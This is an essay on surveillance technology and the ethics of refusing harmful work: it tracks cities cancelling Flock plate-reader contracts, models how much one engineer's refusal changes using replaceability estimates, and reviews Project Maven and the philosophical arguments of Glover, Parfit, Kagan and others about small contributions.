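In July 2026 the Los Angeles police announced that they would not renew their contract with Flock, objecting to terms that gave the company ownership of the data. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) adds that the inspector general had found that police investigated 161 car owners within two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their cars as stolen. But the department had not rejected plate readers. It let the contract lapse and was still negotiating with Flock for a better one in early September. The more lasting change may be that the city's police commissioners must now hear from the public and vote before the department signs any new contract for plate readers.

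The San Francisco Standard counted 82 cancelled Flock contracts between August 2021 and May 2026, 39 of them in the last five months of that period. By the end of August, Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, had counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock, 90 of them in August alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). More have followed, including San Diego, whose council voted unanimously in November to shut off its cameras, as the campaign site DeFlock The USA reported.

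Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* counts contracts that customers suspended or declined to renew as well as those they terminated. It dates each by the vote or announcement, which may come long before the cameras are switched off. Its total of 214 is only about 4 per cent of the communities where Flock operates. In August Langley told Gioino that the company was gaining customers ten times as fast as it was losing them. West Hollywood renewed its contract without changes after residents packed council meetings to object.

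In December, though, Flock cut 391 jobs, about 28 per cent of its staff, after growing more slowly than it had expected. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) connects the cuts with police misuse and cancelled contracts, while ABC News notes that Flock did not name misuse as a reason. Voluntary departures had already reduced the workforce by 18 per cent in October. The company was worth $8.4 billion in April, and within eight months it had lost about two-fifths of its staff, partly because of decisions by councils and officials who could have been told that the cat was out of the bag.

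Getting cameras removed after a contract ends can be slow and a nuisance, but a city that wants them to stop working can disable them itself. *Surprise residents question why Flock cameras remain up* (Kristianto, 2026) reports that many cameras were still standing more than a month after Surprise, Arizona, ended its agreement with Flock and told the company to remove them. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that some police departments have unplugged or removed cameras themselves after Flock ignored their requests. In Lincoln Park, Michigan, the council had the cameras covered with black plastic bags while it decided what to do.

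### State rules and bills in Congress

Two large states with Republican governors restricted plate readers in August 2026. On 28 August, Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. On 31 August, Florida's transport department barred all plate readers from state highways. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had said a few days earlier that where people drive is "none of the government's damn business". Smalley reports that several Florida sheriffs then ended their Flock contracts, and that many chose to stop using its cameras on other roads.

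Congress has done much less. The best-known bill is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop government agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Gioino that the bill keeps winning support, only for someone to block it at the last minute. He thinks it would in effect require the police to get a warrant before buying the kind of location data that plate readers generate. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a department that searches pictures from cameras it pays for itself.

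Courts may restrict warrantless plate-reader searches first. Bowman also pointed to the 2026 decision in *Chatrie v. United States*, which held that the police need a warrant to get a person's precise location history. He argues that this could extend to a plate-reader network large enough to reconstruct someone's daily movements. The October ruling against one police search of Flock's system is a small step in that direction. For now, police departments in most of the United States may buy plate readers and search them without a warrant.

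### What supports the argument

The best evidence for the out-of-the-bag argument is how much surveillance technology customers can now buy. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the reporter Sam Biddle observes that people used to associate these capabilities with the NSA or the CIA, and now "you can just be a contractor in Virginia." Another guest, Jason Koebler of 404 Media, adds that much of the surveillance comes from companies very few people have heard of. If so, closing any one of them would leave customers with plenty of other sellers. Both reporters reject the conclusion that nothing can be done, and Koebler points out that the people driving this can be regulated. But the possibility of regulation doesn't show that one company's abstaining would matter.

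Competition among plate-reader companies has also grown. In 2021 Flock's lead investor, the venture capital firm a16z, called it "effectively the only game in town". In 2026 a city unhappy with Flock can go to Axon, best known for Tasers and police body cameras. Reno's council voted 5–2 in October for an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement with Axon that includes plate readers to replace Flock's (Heath, 2026, *Flock is out in Reno*). In Cleveland the mayor's administration has proposed the same switch (Lewis and Castele, 2026, *Cleveland looks to drop Flock, use Axon license plate readers*). Fairfield, Connecticut, took down all its Flock cameras and put up 54 plate readers from a rival, which Rivers (2026), in *This Town Removed Every Flock Camera*, presents as somewhat ironic for the residents who had wanted the Flock cameras gone.

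The replacement can be worse. Hughes (2026), in *Flock Cameras Are Coming Down Around The Country*, warns that Axon's system could be more intrusive than Flock's. Axon also supplies other technology to many of the same departments, including Cleveland's, so it is well placed to combine plate records with their other data. Reno's new contract commits it for eight years, so it may be harder to leave than the old one.

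*Tempe becomes first in Arizona to ban all Flock-like cameras* (De Young, 2026) reports that Tempe, Arizona, decided in August to remove its Flock cameras and not to look for another company to replace them. By October, it reports, the city had become the first in the state to ban automated plate readers altogether. The ban did not remove every plate reader in Tempe. In August, The State Press' *Flock cameras to remain on ASU campus* (2026) reported that the Arizona State University police, who answer to the university, were keeping theirs.

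Reno's council was willing to keep reading plates as long as Flock wasn't the company doing it, which let a competitor take over, whereas Tempe's council banned the practice. Similarly, Abbott's order names one company's cameras, which leaves room for another's, while Florida's covers every make. We can't tell from a handful of places how often a rival steps in. Secure Justice's tracker doesn't record it, and reporters are probably more likely to write about a city that swaps one set of cameras for another than about a city that does without. But replacement is evidently common enough that a cancelled contract may not mean fewer cameras.

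### The engineer's feature

The engineer's manager said that plate readers and face search are already everywhere. That is nearly true of each separately, at least in the United States. But the feature he wants would combine them, and of the six things to check, only the method is fully public. Reading plates and matching faces are both well understood, and combining them is ordinary software work.

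No product that puts a driver's name beside each plate record appears to be on general sale, though a vendor such as VIDIZMO could quickly start selling one. A department that has Flock and Clearview can already get a similar result by manually copying a driver's picture from Flock into Clearview, if the picture is good enough. An officer has to decide to do that for each car, which takes time and leaves a record of the search in both systems.

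Only some of the necessary cameras are in place. Plate cameras are common, but they often photograph cars from behind, so the driver's face isn't visible. The feature would work with cameras that face oncoming traffic, or with footage from sources such as body cameras and doorbells. The manager might therefore have to persuade customers to install more cameras, which councils are more reluctant to do than at any time since Flock started.

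Her company has contracts with police departments, but they are for evidence software. If it ships the feature as an update, all of those departments could get it at once, quite possibly without any council voting on it. That way, the feature could spread faster than Flock's cameras did, and a city would have to notice it before it could object.

The feature is legal in much of the United States, mostly because no rule forbids it. However, Illinois restricts what private companies may do with facial data, Oakland bars its own departments from using face recognition, and Tempe has banned the plate readers that the feature depends on. In the EU, a version that relied on a scraped database like Clearview's would conflict with the AI Act.

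The last thing to check is the data. Departments already hold plate records, and they or their suppliers hold images of faces, but a list of who was driving each car, and where, does not exist until software like hers creates it. A company can later withdraw the feature and a city can cancel the contract, but names that officers have already exported, shared with another agency or written into a case file will be much harder to get back.

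## Estimating what one refusal would change

The engineer can't know what would happen if she refused to link plate records to face search, but she can estimate it. She has to guess how much harm the feature would do, how likely someone else would be to build it, how much later their version would arrive, and how harmful it would be compared with hers.

### The calculation

Call the full harm *H* and the chance that a substitute does the work *p*. If nobody takes over, refusing prevents all of *H*, and the chance of that is 1 − *p*. If somebody does take over, refusing prevents only the harm that the feature would have done during the delay (*D*), plus whatever harm people escape because the substitute's version works less well (*Q*). To combine the two outcomes, she multiplies each by its chance and adds them:

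harm avoided by refusing = (1 − *p*) × *H* + *p* × (*D* + *Q*)

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the feature would do 10 units of harm a month, after subtracting the good it does by helping to solve crimes, and that police would use it for 60 months. *H* is then 600 units. She puts the chance of a substitute at 90 per cent, so *p* is 0.9. The substitute would need two extra months to learn how the plate records work, which makes *D* 20 units. His version would find slightly fewer faces and do 5 per cent less harm over the remaining 58 months. Five per cent of 580 units is 29, which is *Q*. So refusing would avoid

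0.1 × 600 + 0.9 × (20 + 29) = 60 + 44.1 = 104.1 units,

or about 17 per cent of the total.

Her refusal will prevent 600 units if nobody takes over and 49 if someone does. The expected value, 104.1, is roughly the average per refusal if many engineers in her position refused. More than half of that average comes from the one-in-ten chance that nobody takes over.

Her manager was right that refusing would probably not stop the feature. But refusing still makes a difference unless a substitute is certain, starts at once and builds something just as harmful, or the effects happen to cancel out.

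The 20 units for delay assume that a state law or a newer product will end the feature's use on a fixed date, so that two months' delay means two months less use. If police would instead use it for 60 months from whenever it arrives, the delay only postpones the harm. In that case *D* is 0, *Q* is 5 per cent of all 600 units, and refusing avoids 87 units.

*H* should include only the harm that the feature would add, because officers with Flock and Clearview can already identify drivers by hand. If the engineer counts every case of stalking with a plate reader, she will overestimate the harm she can prevent, even if her estimate of *p* is accurate.

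### Varying the chance and the delay

The table gives the share of the 600 units that refusing would avoid, for different values of *p* and different delays. The end date is still fixed, and the substitute's version still does 5 per cent less harm.

| Chance of a substitute | No delay | 2 months' delay | 12 months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 54% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 17% | 32% |
| 0.99 | 6% | 9% | 25% |
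| 1 | 5% | 8% | 24% |

When a substitute is as likely as not, the length of the delay hardly affects how much harm a refusal avoids. When a substitute is nearly certain, refusing achieves little unless the delay is long, and a 12-month delay accounts for most of the harm avoided. An engineer who is sure that someone will replace her should therefore focus more on how soon that would happen. Expertise tends to affect both the chance of replacement and its speed. If she is the only one who understands how the plate records are stored, her manager may not find a substitute, and any substitute he finds will be slow.

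The manager's past behaviour is better evidence about *p* than the size of his team, though people often estimate *p* by counting who could do the work. Suppose ten colleagues could, and each has an even chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is about one in a thousand, so *p* is about 0.999 if the manager keeps asking until someone agrees. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that he shelves the feature after the first refusal, because the deadline is close or the lawyers get nervous, *p* is at most 0.9 however many colleagues he has. She could find out whether he has dropped a feature before when someone declined it, and whether anyone on the team has six free weeks.

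### When refusing makes things worse

*Q* can be negative. Suppose the engineer would make the feature ask for a case number before each search, and the substitute would leave that out because it annoys customers. Say his version does 25 per cent more harm than hers. Over 58 months that adds 145 units, so if he takes over, the delay saves 20 and the worse design costs 145. The calculation becomes

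0.1 × 600 + 0.9 × (20 − 145) = −52.5 units.

On these figures, her refusal would, on average, increase the harm. Refusing would break even if the substitute were about 15 per cent more harmful than she is. If *p* were only 0.5, refusing would avoid 237.5 units even with the worse substitute, because it would be much more likely to stop the feature altogether.

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a similar example in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). An engineer at a petrochemical company who cares about the climate might produce less carbon dioxide than the person who would otherwise have the job. MacAskill also gives a real example, Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have and used the money to save 1,200 Jewish workers.

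Schindler controlled his factories, however, and the engineer controls much less. If the case-number prompt is already in the specification, the substitute will build it too. If her manager would order her to remove it, her version will end up no better than the substitute's. The argument for staying to limit the damage holds only if she could get a particular safeguard into the product that a substitute would leave out. She can test this before deciding by asking the manager whether the prompt can stay.

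### One fewer willing worker

So far *p* has been about one task at one company. Another way to estimate replaceability is to ask how employment in a whole industry changes when one fewer person is willing to work in it.

How much one refusal would change depends on *elasticity*, which measures how strongly a quantity responds to a change in price. If employers hire 1 per cent fewer people when wages rise by 1 per cent, the elasticity of labour demand is 1 (ignoring the minus sign). If the same rise makes 2 per cent more people willing to do the work, the elasticity of labour supply is 2.

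Imagine an industry with 10,000 engineers, 300 of whom decide never to work in it again. Employers are now 300 people short, so they offer higher wages. A rise of 1 per cent attracts 200 new people and makes employers drop 100 posts, which closes the gap. Three hundred people left and employment fell by 100, so each person who left reduced it by a third of a job on average. In general,

fall in employment per person who leaves = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity),

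which here is 1 ÷ (1 + 2). Nobody can see a third of a job disappear. One engineer's exit will usually change nothing and will occasionally tip an employer into dropping a whole post, and how to judge contributions of that sort is a question of its own.

One more applicant always adds between 0 and 1 jobs to a field. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, estimates the figure for different kinds of work. It is almost zero where a profession limits its numbers, as British barristers do. In banking and consultancy, where people can easily take their skills elsewhere, it is probably less than half. It is probably more than half in charities, whose staff often strongly want that kind of work, and close to one in posts so specialised that the employer can't fill them.

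These estimates are reasoned guesses, because economists have measured few of the elasticities needed. For nurses choosing between hospitals, 80,000 Hours cites one study that estimated a supply elasticity between 1.3 and 3.8 and a later one that estimated 0.1. With a demand elasticity of 1, the formula gives between a fifth and nine-tenths of a job. Benjamin Todd, the organisation's chief executive, offered 0.5 as an average in his interview with Arden Koehler, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). Koehler replied that this sounded "suspiciously convenient".

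For surveillance software, a figure below a half seems plausible. Programmers can move between industries easily, which makes supply elastic, and 80,000 Hours suspects that firms built on expertise can't easily do without it, which makes demand inelastic. But if many programmers won't work on surveillance at any price, vendors will have more trouble replacing those who leave.

The blogger Ben Kuhn argues in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some firms don't fit this picture. He describes firms such as Jane Street, a trading company, as hiring everyone who is good enough, so nobody replaces a person who declines. Paul Christiano, a researcher, objected in a comment that such firms still have to decide what counts as good enough, and will raise or lower the bar as applicants become easier or harder to find. Over a few years, that brings the result back towards what supply and demand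 would predict. Christiano is probably right about the long run, but a start-up might take years to adjust in this way. Flock was growing fast until recently and may once have hired everyone who was good enough. Since its layoffs in December 2026, it is presumably not short of applicants.

The third of a job is not a value for 1 − *p*. An engineer who refuses one feature and keeps her job hasn't left the industry, so the effect of her refusal depends on whether a colleague picks up the work. If she resigns, the industry may end up with slightly fewer engineers, but her old employer may still build the feature and drop something less profitable. Harm also doesn't fall in proportion to jobs, since a short-staffed firm can ask its remaining staff to work longer hours.

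### What everyone would otherwise have done

A substitute who takes the job leaves other work. Suppose he leaves another face-search company, where his work did 40 units of harm, and that company never fills his post. Refusing then avoids another 0.9 × 40 = 36 units, which brings the total to about 140. If he instead leaves a hospital software firm, where his work did 40 units of good, refusing avoids about 68 units of harm on net.

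Usually, though, his old employer replaces him as well, and that replacement leaves a job too. In his thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) called this the iteration effect and criticised the "simple analysis", which compares a person only with their immediate replacement. An engineer can't trace the whole chain of replacements, but she can often trace the first link, because a manager who reassigns work inside the company usually takes someone off a project she knows about.

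She should also count the good she would do with the time freed by refusing, but only the part that would not have happened without her. Suppose she would write the software for blurring bystanders' faces, which would prevent 30 units of harm. If nobody else would have written it, refusing is worth 134.1 units rather than 104.1. But if the colleague who takes over the plate feature would otherwise have written the blurring software, the two have only swapped tasks, and the extra 30 units should not be counted.

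### Replaceability in career advice

Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have argued more than anyone else about how much one person's refusal changes. *The replaceability effect*, an early post by 80,000 Hours, considers someone who goes into investment banking to give away half their income. If they declined the job, another applicant would take it and probably give very little to charity. On this reasoning, taking the job does less harm than it seems to, and the donations are a real gain.

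The post was more guarded than most versions of the out-of-the-bag argument. "Obviously, though, there is still a harm," the writer noted, and advised against taking such a job without a plan to do something pretty good with it. The writer planned two more articles, on what happens if everyone reasons this way and on whether this is the right way to reason at all. But the post also claims in brackets that a banker who has no free choices to make in the job does no harm by being the banker. Surveillance engineers could easily repeat this mistake, because an engineer who follows her specification to the letter may still deliver the feature two months before anyone else could have.

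MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours with Todd, went further in his 2013 paper. He argued that it is often ethically better to donate from a well-paid but "morally controversial" career than from a badly paid innocuous one. His examples of controversial careers included petrochemicals and the arms industry. He excluded "reprehensible" ones such as hit man or concentration camp guard, even though other people would presumably fill those posts too, so he didn't think replaceability was enough to justify a job. He also acknowledged that a substitute may harm different people. A wheat trader, for example, will make different trades from their replacement, and some of the people who lose out would otherwise have been fine.

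These arguments depend heavily on the donations. The banker and the petrochemical engineer make the world better by giving away money that a replacement would have kept. An engineer who cites replaceability and keeps her salary can argue that her work does less harm than it appears to, but the only good she can weigh against that harm is the good the feature does, and most of that would also have happened without her.

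Kuhn thought effective altruists were exaggerating, and wrote that they should "under no circumstances" use replaceability as a general answer to objections about harmful jobs. Todd commented underneath that 80,000 Hours had never claimed that a replaceable person's direct impact was zero. He conceded more in his July 2015 post for 80,000 Hours, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. There he wrote that the organisation had sometimes given a "misleadingly simple" account, in which a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. He apologised, mainly because he feared the idea had put people off good jobs in which they wrongly thought they would make no difference.

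Todd's reasons for changing the emphasis apply to the engineer. Replaceability shows that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm." Employers sometimes can't find anyone else at the same salary. The person hired is also usually the best candidate, so probably better at the job than the runner-up. In a harmful job that means doing more harm, as Koehler pointed out to Todd five years later.

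80,000 Hours' later article *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises against seriously harmful careers in the vast majority of cases, even for people who expect a replacement to do the same work. It allows exceptions, for example where the benefits are around 100 times the harms. Its list of jobs to avoid includes weapons development but not surveillance, though the article warns that the list is not based on thorough research.

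Some of the article's reasons have little to do with what a refusal would change for the people under surveillance. It warns that a harmful job can damage a whole movement's reputation, which matters a great deal to effective altruists and hardly at all to a typical software engineer. The 2014 and 2015 posts give reasons to doubt that a substitute fully offsets a refusal, and those reasons don't depend on concerns about reputation. A vendor who treats replaceability as a complete excuse is relying on a version of the idea that its best-known advocates have withdrawn.

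### Project Maven

Project Maven is probably the best-known case of one company taking over work another refused. The Pentagon started the programme in 2017 to find objects in drone footage with machine learning, and Google was one of its contractors. In the spring of 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project. In June, Google decided not to renew its contract, which ran into 2019, and Palantir took on the work.

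By 2026 the programme was far larger. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract to extend its Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The system combines intelligence and other data for commanders and helps them choose targets faster. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. His colleague Cameron Stanley said that Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the end of November, Poland bought the system too (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to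 power military decision-making with AI*).

Anyone who predicted in 2018 that the Pentagon would find another supplier was right. The programme continued after Google's refusal, so with hindsight the term (1 − *p*) × *H* is zero. The public record contains very little information about the other term, *D* + *Q*.

The programme's size in 2026 doesn't show how long Google's departure delayed it, if it did at all. Estimating the delay would mean comparing when Palantir and the other contractors reached a given stage with when Google would have reached it, but Google never built its version of the later programme. Maven has also grown for other reasons. Mazol linked this year's doubling in users to the war with Iran, which would have raised demand for almost any supplier's system.

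The effect on price is just as unclear. With one fewer strong bidder, the Pentagon may have paid more, which might have left it less to spend on something else. The billion-dollar ceiling doesn't show whether the Pentagon paid more, because it covers a much broader product than the drone-footage analysis Google worked on.

Google's replacement could have been better or worse at the job. Google was very good at image recognition in 2018, so the first substitute may well have been worse. But Palantir wanted military work, and over eight years it may have built a more powerful targeting system than Google's staff would have tolerated. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Google's refusal delayed the programme by one year and that Palantir's version did 15 per cent more harm in each of the remaining seven. If Google's version would have done one unit of harm a year, the total is 8.05 units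 with the refusal and 8 without it, so the delay and the extra harm almost cancel. A critic of Maven who is sure that the refusal helped and a cynic who is sure that it didn't are both relying on numbers that nobody has. Someone who thinks Maven saves lives can do the same sum with the signs reversed.

Maven also makes replacement look easier than it is for most projects. The Pentagon has an enormous budget and doesn't give up on a capability because one supplier leaves. It also had other software to fall back on. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems. The engineer's manager has a smaller budget and other features to ship, and if he drops this one because she refused, no newspaper will report it. The famous cases are therefore a poor sample for estimating *p*.

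### Common mistakes in the estimate

The most common mistake is to round "likely" up to "certain". If the engineer changes her *p* from 0.9 to 1, the harm avoided falls by more than half, from 104.1 units to 49. *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist*, a blog post about career choice and political change, notes in a footnote that an estimate can use a 5 per cent chance or a 70 per cent one, and "it's just 'impossible' and 'inevitable' that break estimates." People who say that a feature is coming anyway have usually considered whether it is likely without estimating how likely.

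Another mistake is to ignore delay because it sounds temporary. Even if someone else is certain to build the feature, a year's delay in the example avoids about a quarter of the harm. A delay can also matter more than its length suggests if a council or legislature votes during it. A vendor that planned to launch in Tempe in September 2026 but was two months late would have run into the city's new ban on plate readers. The engineer should therefore look up when the councils and legislatures that matter to her product will vote. If no such vote is coming and the feature has no fixed end date, she shouldn't count the delay as avoiding any harm.

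The person estimating *p* may also stand to gain from a high figure. 80,000 Hours advises particular caution about any estimate that would let the estimator keep money, status or influence. If the engineer writes 0.99 instead of 0.9 because she wants to keep her job, the estimated harm avoided drops to about 55 units, and nobody could show that she was being dishonest. Her manager has the same bias because he wants the feature built. Someone who has already resigned is tempted the other way, because they would like to think that resigning mattered. The engineer is likely to get a better guess from a friend in another industry, who gains nothing either way, if she describes the team and the deadline without revealing which answer she wants.

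## Judging small contributions by many people

An engineer who leaves the surveillance industry probably won't reduce the number of jobs in it, so she may conclude that her work is too small to matter. A worker who labels one face in a training set of ten million images can conclude the same, and so can officials in a town that adds one license plate reader to a network of 100,000.

This excuse sounds like "someone else would do it", and people often use both at once, but it depends on a different fact. If the worker refuses to label his image, nobody has to replace him, because the vendor can train its software almost as well on 9,999,999 images. The replacement formula doesn't settle his case, because even if the chance of a substitute is zero, he can still say that refusing would prevent no harm.

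In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) argues that philosophers often confuse two problems, which she calls open and closed cases. In an open case, people can still prevent the harm if enough of them act, and the puzzle is why any one of them should bother. In a closed case, the harm will happen whatever anyone does from now on, and the puzzle is why a person should still avoid being one of its causes. The image labeller faces the first problem, and an engineer whom a colleague is certain to replace faces the second.

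### Glover's list of excuses

Jonathan Glover sorted these excuses into two kinds in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 essay that later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). Some people admit that their act makes a difference but call it insignificant. A couple may think that one more child hardly affects overpopulation, or a potential donor may think that a gift to famine relief is too small to matter. Others deny that their act makes any difference. A scientist may take a job developing chemical weapons on the grounds that someone else would do it otherwise, and many people don't vote because they think one person can't change the result.

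Calling a contribution insignificant is sometimes a mistake about scale. If a donation would save one person from starving, saving that person matters regardless of how many others it fails to save. A vendor makes a similar mistake if it dismisses the harm to one woman stalked with its tool because police run millions of lawful searches.

Glover distinguished two kinds of threshold for the harder cases, in which the effect on each person really is tiny. An *absolute threshold* is a sharp line between two outcomes. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, the other loses with 999 and wins with 1,001. A *discrimination threshold* is the smallest difference that people can notice. Someone who runs a heater during an electricity shortage might lengthen everyone's power cut by a hundredth of a second. Nobody would notice that, but the cuts get longer as more people do it.

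In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred unarmed people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later they plan another raid but begin to have moral doubts. Each plate holds 100 beans, so this time each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. In the passage that Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) reprints, Glover explains that "the pleasure derived from one baked bean is below the discrimination threshold", so the bandits leave believing that they have done no harm.

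The villagers are just as hungry after the second raid as after the first. If each stolen bean counted as zero harm, the ten thousand thefts would add up to zero harm, which can't be right. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, an unnoticeable contribution counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm. If it takes a hundred similar acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. He called this the *principle of divisibility*.

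Plate readers can work in much the same way. Suppose a hundred towns each put up one camera, and a commuter passes all of them in a normal month. One camera shows only that his car went through a junction, but together they show where he sleeps and works, and whom he visits at weekends. If any one town took its camera down, the police would still know all of this, so every town can say its camera is harmless. By Glover's principle, though, each town causes about a hundredth of the intrusion.

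The bean case doesn't prove that every small contribution counts. It doesn't apply to all-or-nothing outcomes, and Glover accepted that a vote for a candidate who would win or lose anyway has no effect on who wins. It also doesn't answer the replacement excuse. If one bandit stays at home, every villager keeps a bean, unless another bandit takes his place. Glover was also inclined to think that a contribution counts for nothing if the total will certainly never become noticeable, as when only one person in the country ignores an appeal to save electricity. On that view, a town with the only plate reader for 200 miles might have a good excuse, at least until neighbouring towns buy their own.

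People often reply to these excuses by asking, "What if everyone did that?" Glover thought this question either adds nothing or leads to bad decisions. He drew on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a fully described version of the question has the same answer as "What will happen if I do it?" For example, "What if everyone labelled faces?" becomes "What if everyone whose label would make no difference labelled a face?", which leaves the worker with his original excuse that his label makes no difference. If the question leaves out how other people will actually behave, acting on the answer can lead to disaster. A country might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and then find that it was the only one.

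### Parfit's moral mathematics

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, identified five mistakes people make when counting the effects of what they do with others. One is to credit each person with an equal share of the total. Suppose floodwater is rising around a hundred trapped miners, and it takes four people standing on a platform to lift them out. Four people are ready to do it, and a fifth could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If all five stand on the platform, each one's share is 20 lives, which seems better than ten. But the other four can save the miners without the fifth, so his joining saves no one and leaves the ten to die.

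Dividing the total can also make a contribution look too small. If saving a hundred people takes four rescuers and only four are available, each of them decides whether all hundred live, although each one's share is only 25. An engineer on a team of 50 may therefore be wrong to say that she is responsible for only 2 per cent of a product. Her refusal would prevent all of the harm if the company couldn't ship the product without her, but none of it if the other 49 could finish just as quickly.

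Parfit thought it was also a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference, given what the other does, so someone who counts only the effects of each act must conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit's answer is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act by itself harms no one. He limited the set to the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This excludes bystanders, because the man would have lived if the two gunmen alone had acted differently.

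Ignoring small chances is another of the mistakes. Parfit used an estimate that a voter in a large, closely fought American state had about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a presidential election. Because the country then had about two hundred million people, the expected benefit of one vote for the better candidate was twice what the average American would gain from that candidate's victory. That can easily outweigh the effort of voting. Very small risks also matter when people take them many times. Engineers who ignored a one-in-a-million daily chance of disaster in each part of a nuclear reactor would soon have a disaster if there were enough reactors.

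The last two mistakes are to ignore effects on other people because they are very small, or because nobody can perceive them. In Parfit's example of the Harmless Torturers, a thousand torturers used to have one victim each. Each torturer turned a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim could not feel the difference made by any single turn, but together the turns caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought each torturer was acting just as wrongly as before.

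There are two ways to explain why the torturers act wrongly. One is that each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain for each of a thousand people, which comes to a great deal of pain altogether. This works only if pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, which Parfit believed and many people deny. The other is that each torturer knows that together they cause severe suffering. Parfit preferred to rely on the second because it is less controversial. To test the difference, he imagined a day when the victims are already in pain from natural causes and only one torturer comes to work and presses his button once. Parfit was inclined to think that this man acts wrongly too, but he knew many people who disagreed.

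Under the second explanation, it can be wrong for the image labeller to add even a single label, because he knowingly joins in producing the millions of labels that together make the software good enough to track people. If the vendor told him only that he was drawing boxes around heads for a photo app, this explanation doesn't apply to him, because he didn't knowingly help make tracking software.

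Shelly Kagan later doubted that this solves the problem for consequentialists. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) he accepted that a group might have a duty to act differently, but pointed out that "I am not the group, but only a member". It isn't clear whether each member inherits the group's duty, or what a member should do when that duty conflicts with the individual act that would do the most good. For example, a labeller might give his wages to a clinic, and the donation might do more good than his few labels do harm.

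### The threshold argument

Kagan thinks that consequentialists can do without group duties, because the person who says "I make no difference" is usually wrong about the odds. Many outcomes change only each time contributions reach a certain number. His example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens farms raise, but every 25th purchase triggers an order for 25 more. If a customer has no idea how close the butcher is to his next order, the chance that one purchase triggers it is 1 in 25. The expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered each chicken separately.

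The same calculation works for any number. If a change happens once in every *N* contributions and is *N* units large, each contribution has an expected effect of 1/*N* × *N* = 1 unit.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a city council promises to switch off its plate readers in one more district for every 100 residents who object, and that each district switched off prevents 100 abusive searches. Most objections will change nothing. If 267 residents object, for example, the council switches off the readers in two districts, as it would have with 266. But if exactly 300 object, the third district would have kept its readers if any one of them had not objected. A resident who can't predict the total has a 1 in 100 chance of making that difference and preventing 100 searches, so on average one objection prevents one search.

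Kagan accepted that the argument depends on the resident's ignorance. If the city clerk tells her that exactly 266 others have objected and that nobody else will, her objection has no expected effect.

The argument also doesn't apply directly where each contribution makes only an imperceptible difference, as with the torturers. Kagan responds that such cases are impossible. A victim repeatedly asked "Are you in pain?" as a thousand switches are turned on one by one would say no with none on and yes with all of them on. The answer must therefore change at some switch, and that switch makes a perceptible difference. Nefsky doesn't find this convincing, and philosophers still disagree about vague boundaries and about how far to trust people's reports of their own pain.

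The dispute about imperceptible harm matters less for surveillance than it seems to, because much of the harm consists of separate events that either happen or don't, such as police stopping an innocent driver. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten million labels together let face search make 100,000 more identifications. The vendor's engineers couldn't measure what one label adds to the software's accuracy, but each label adds a hundredth of an identification on average, so a worker who labels 2,000 faces a week contributes about 20. But the feeling of being watched comes in degrees, so the dispute is still relevant there.

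### When the system has slack

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that the average used in the threshold argument is often the wrong number. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print 25,000 the next month if he ever sold more than 18,000. The threshold argument would give each customer a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing him to print 5,000 more shirts, so buying one shirt would cause one more to be printed on average. But given his usual sales, Richard has virtually no chance of selling exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

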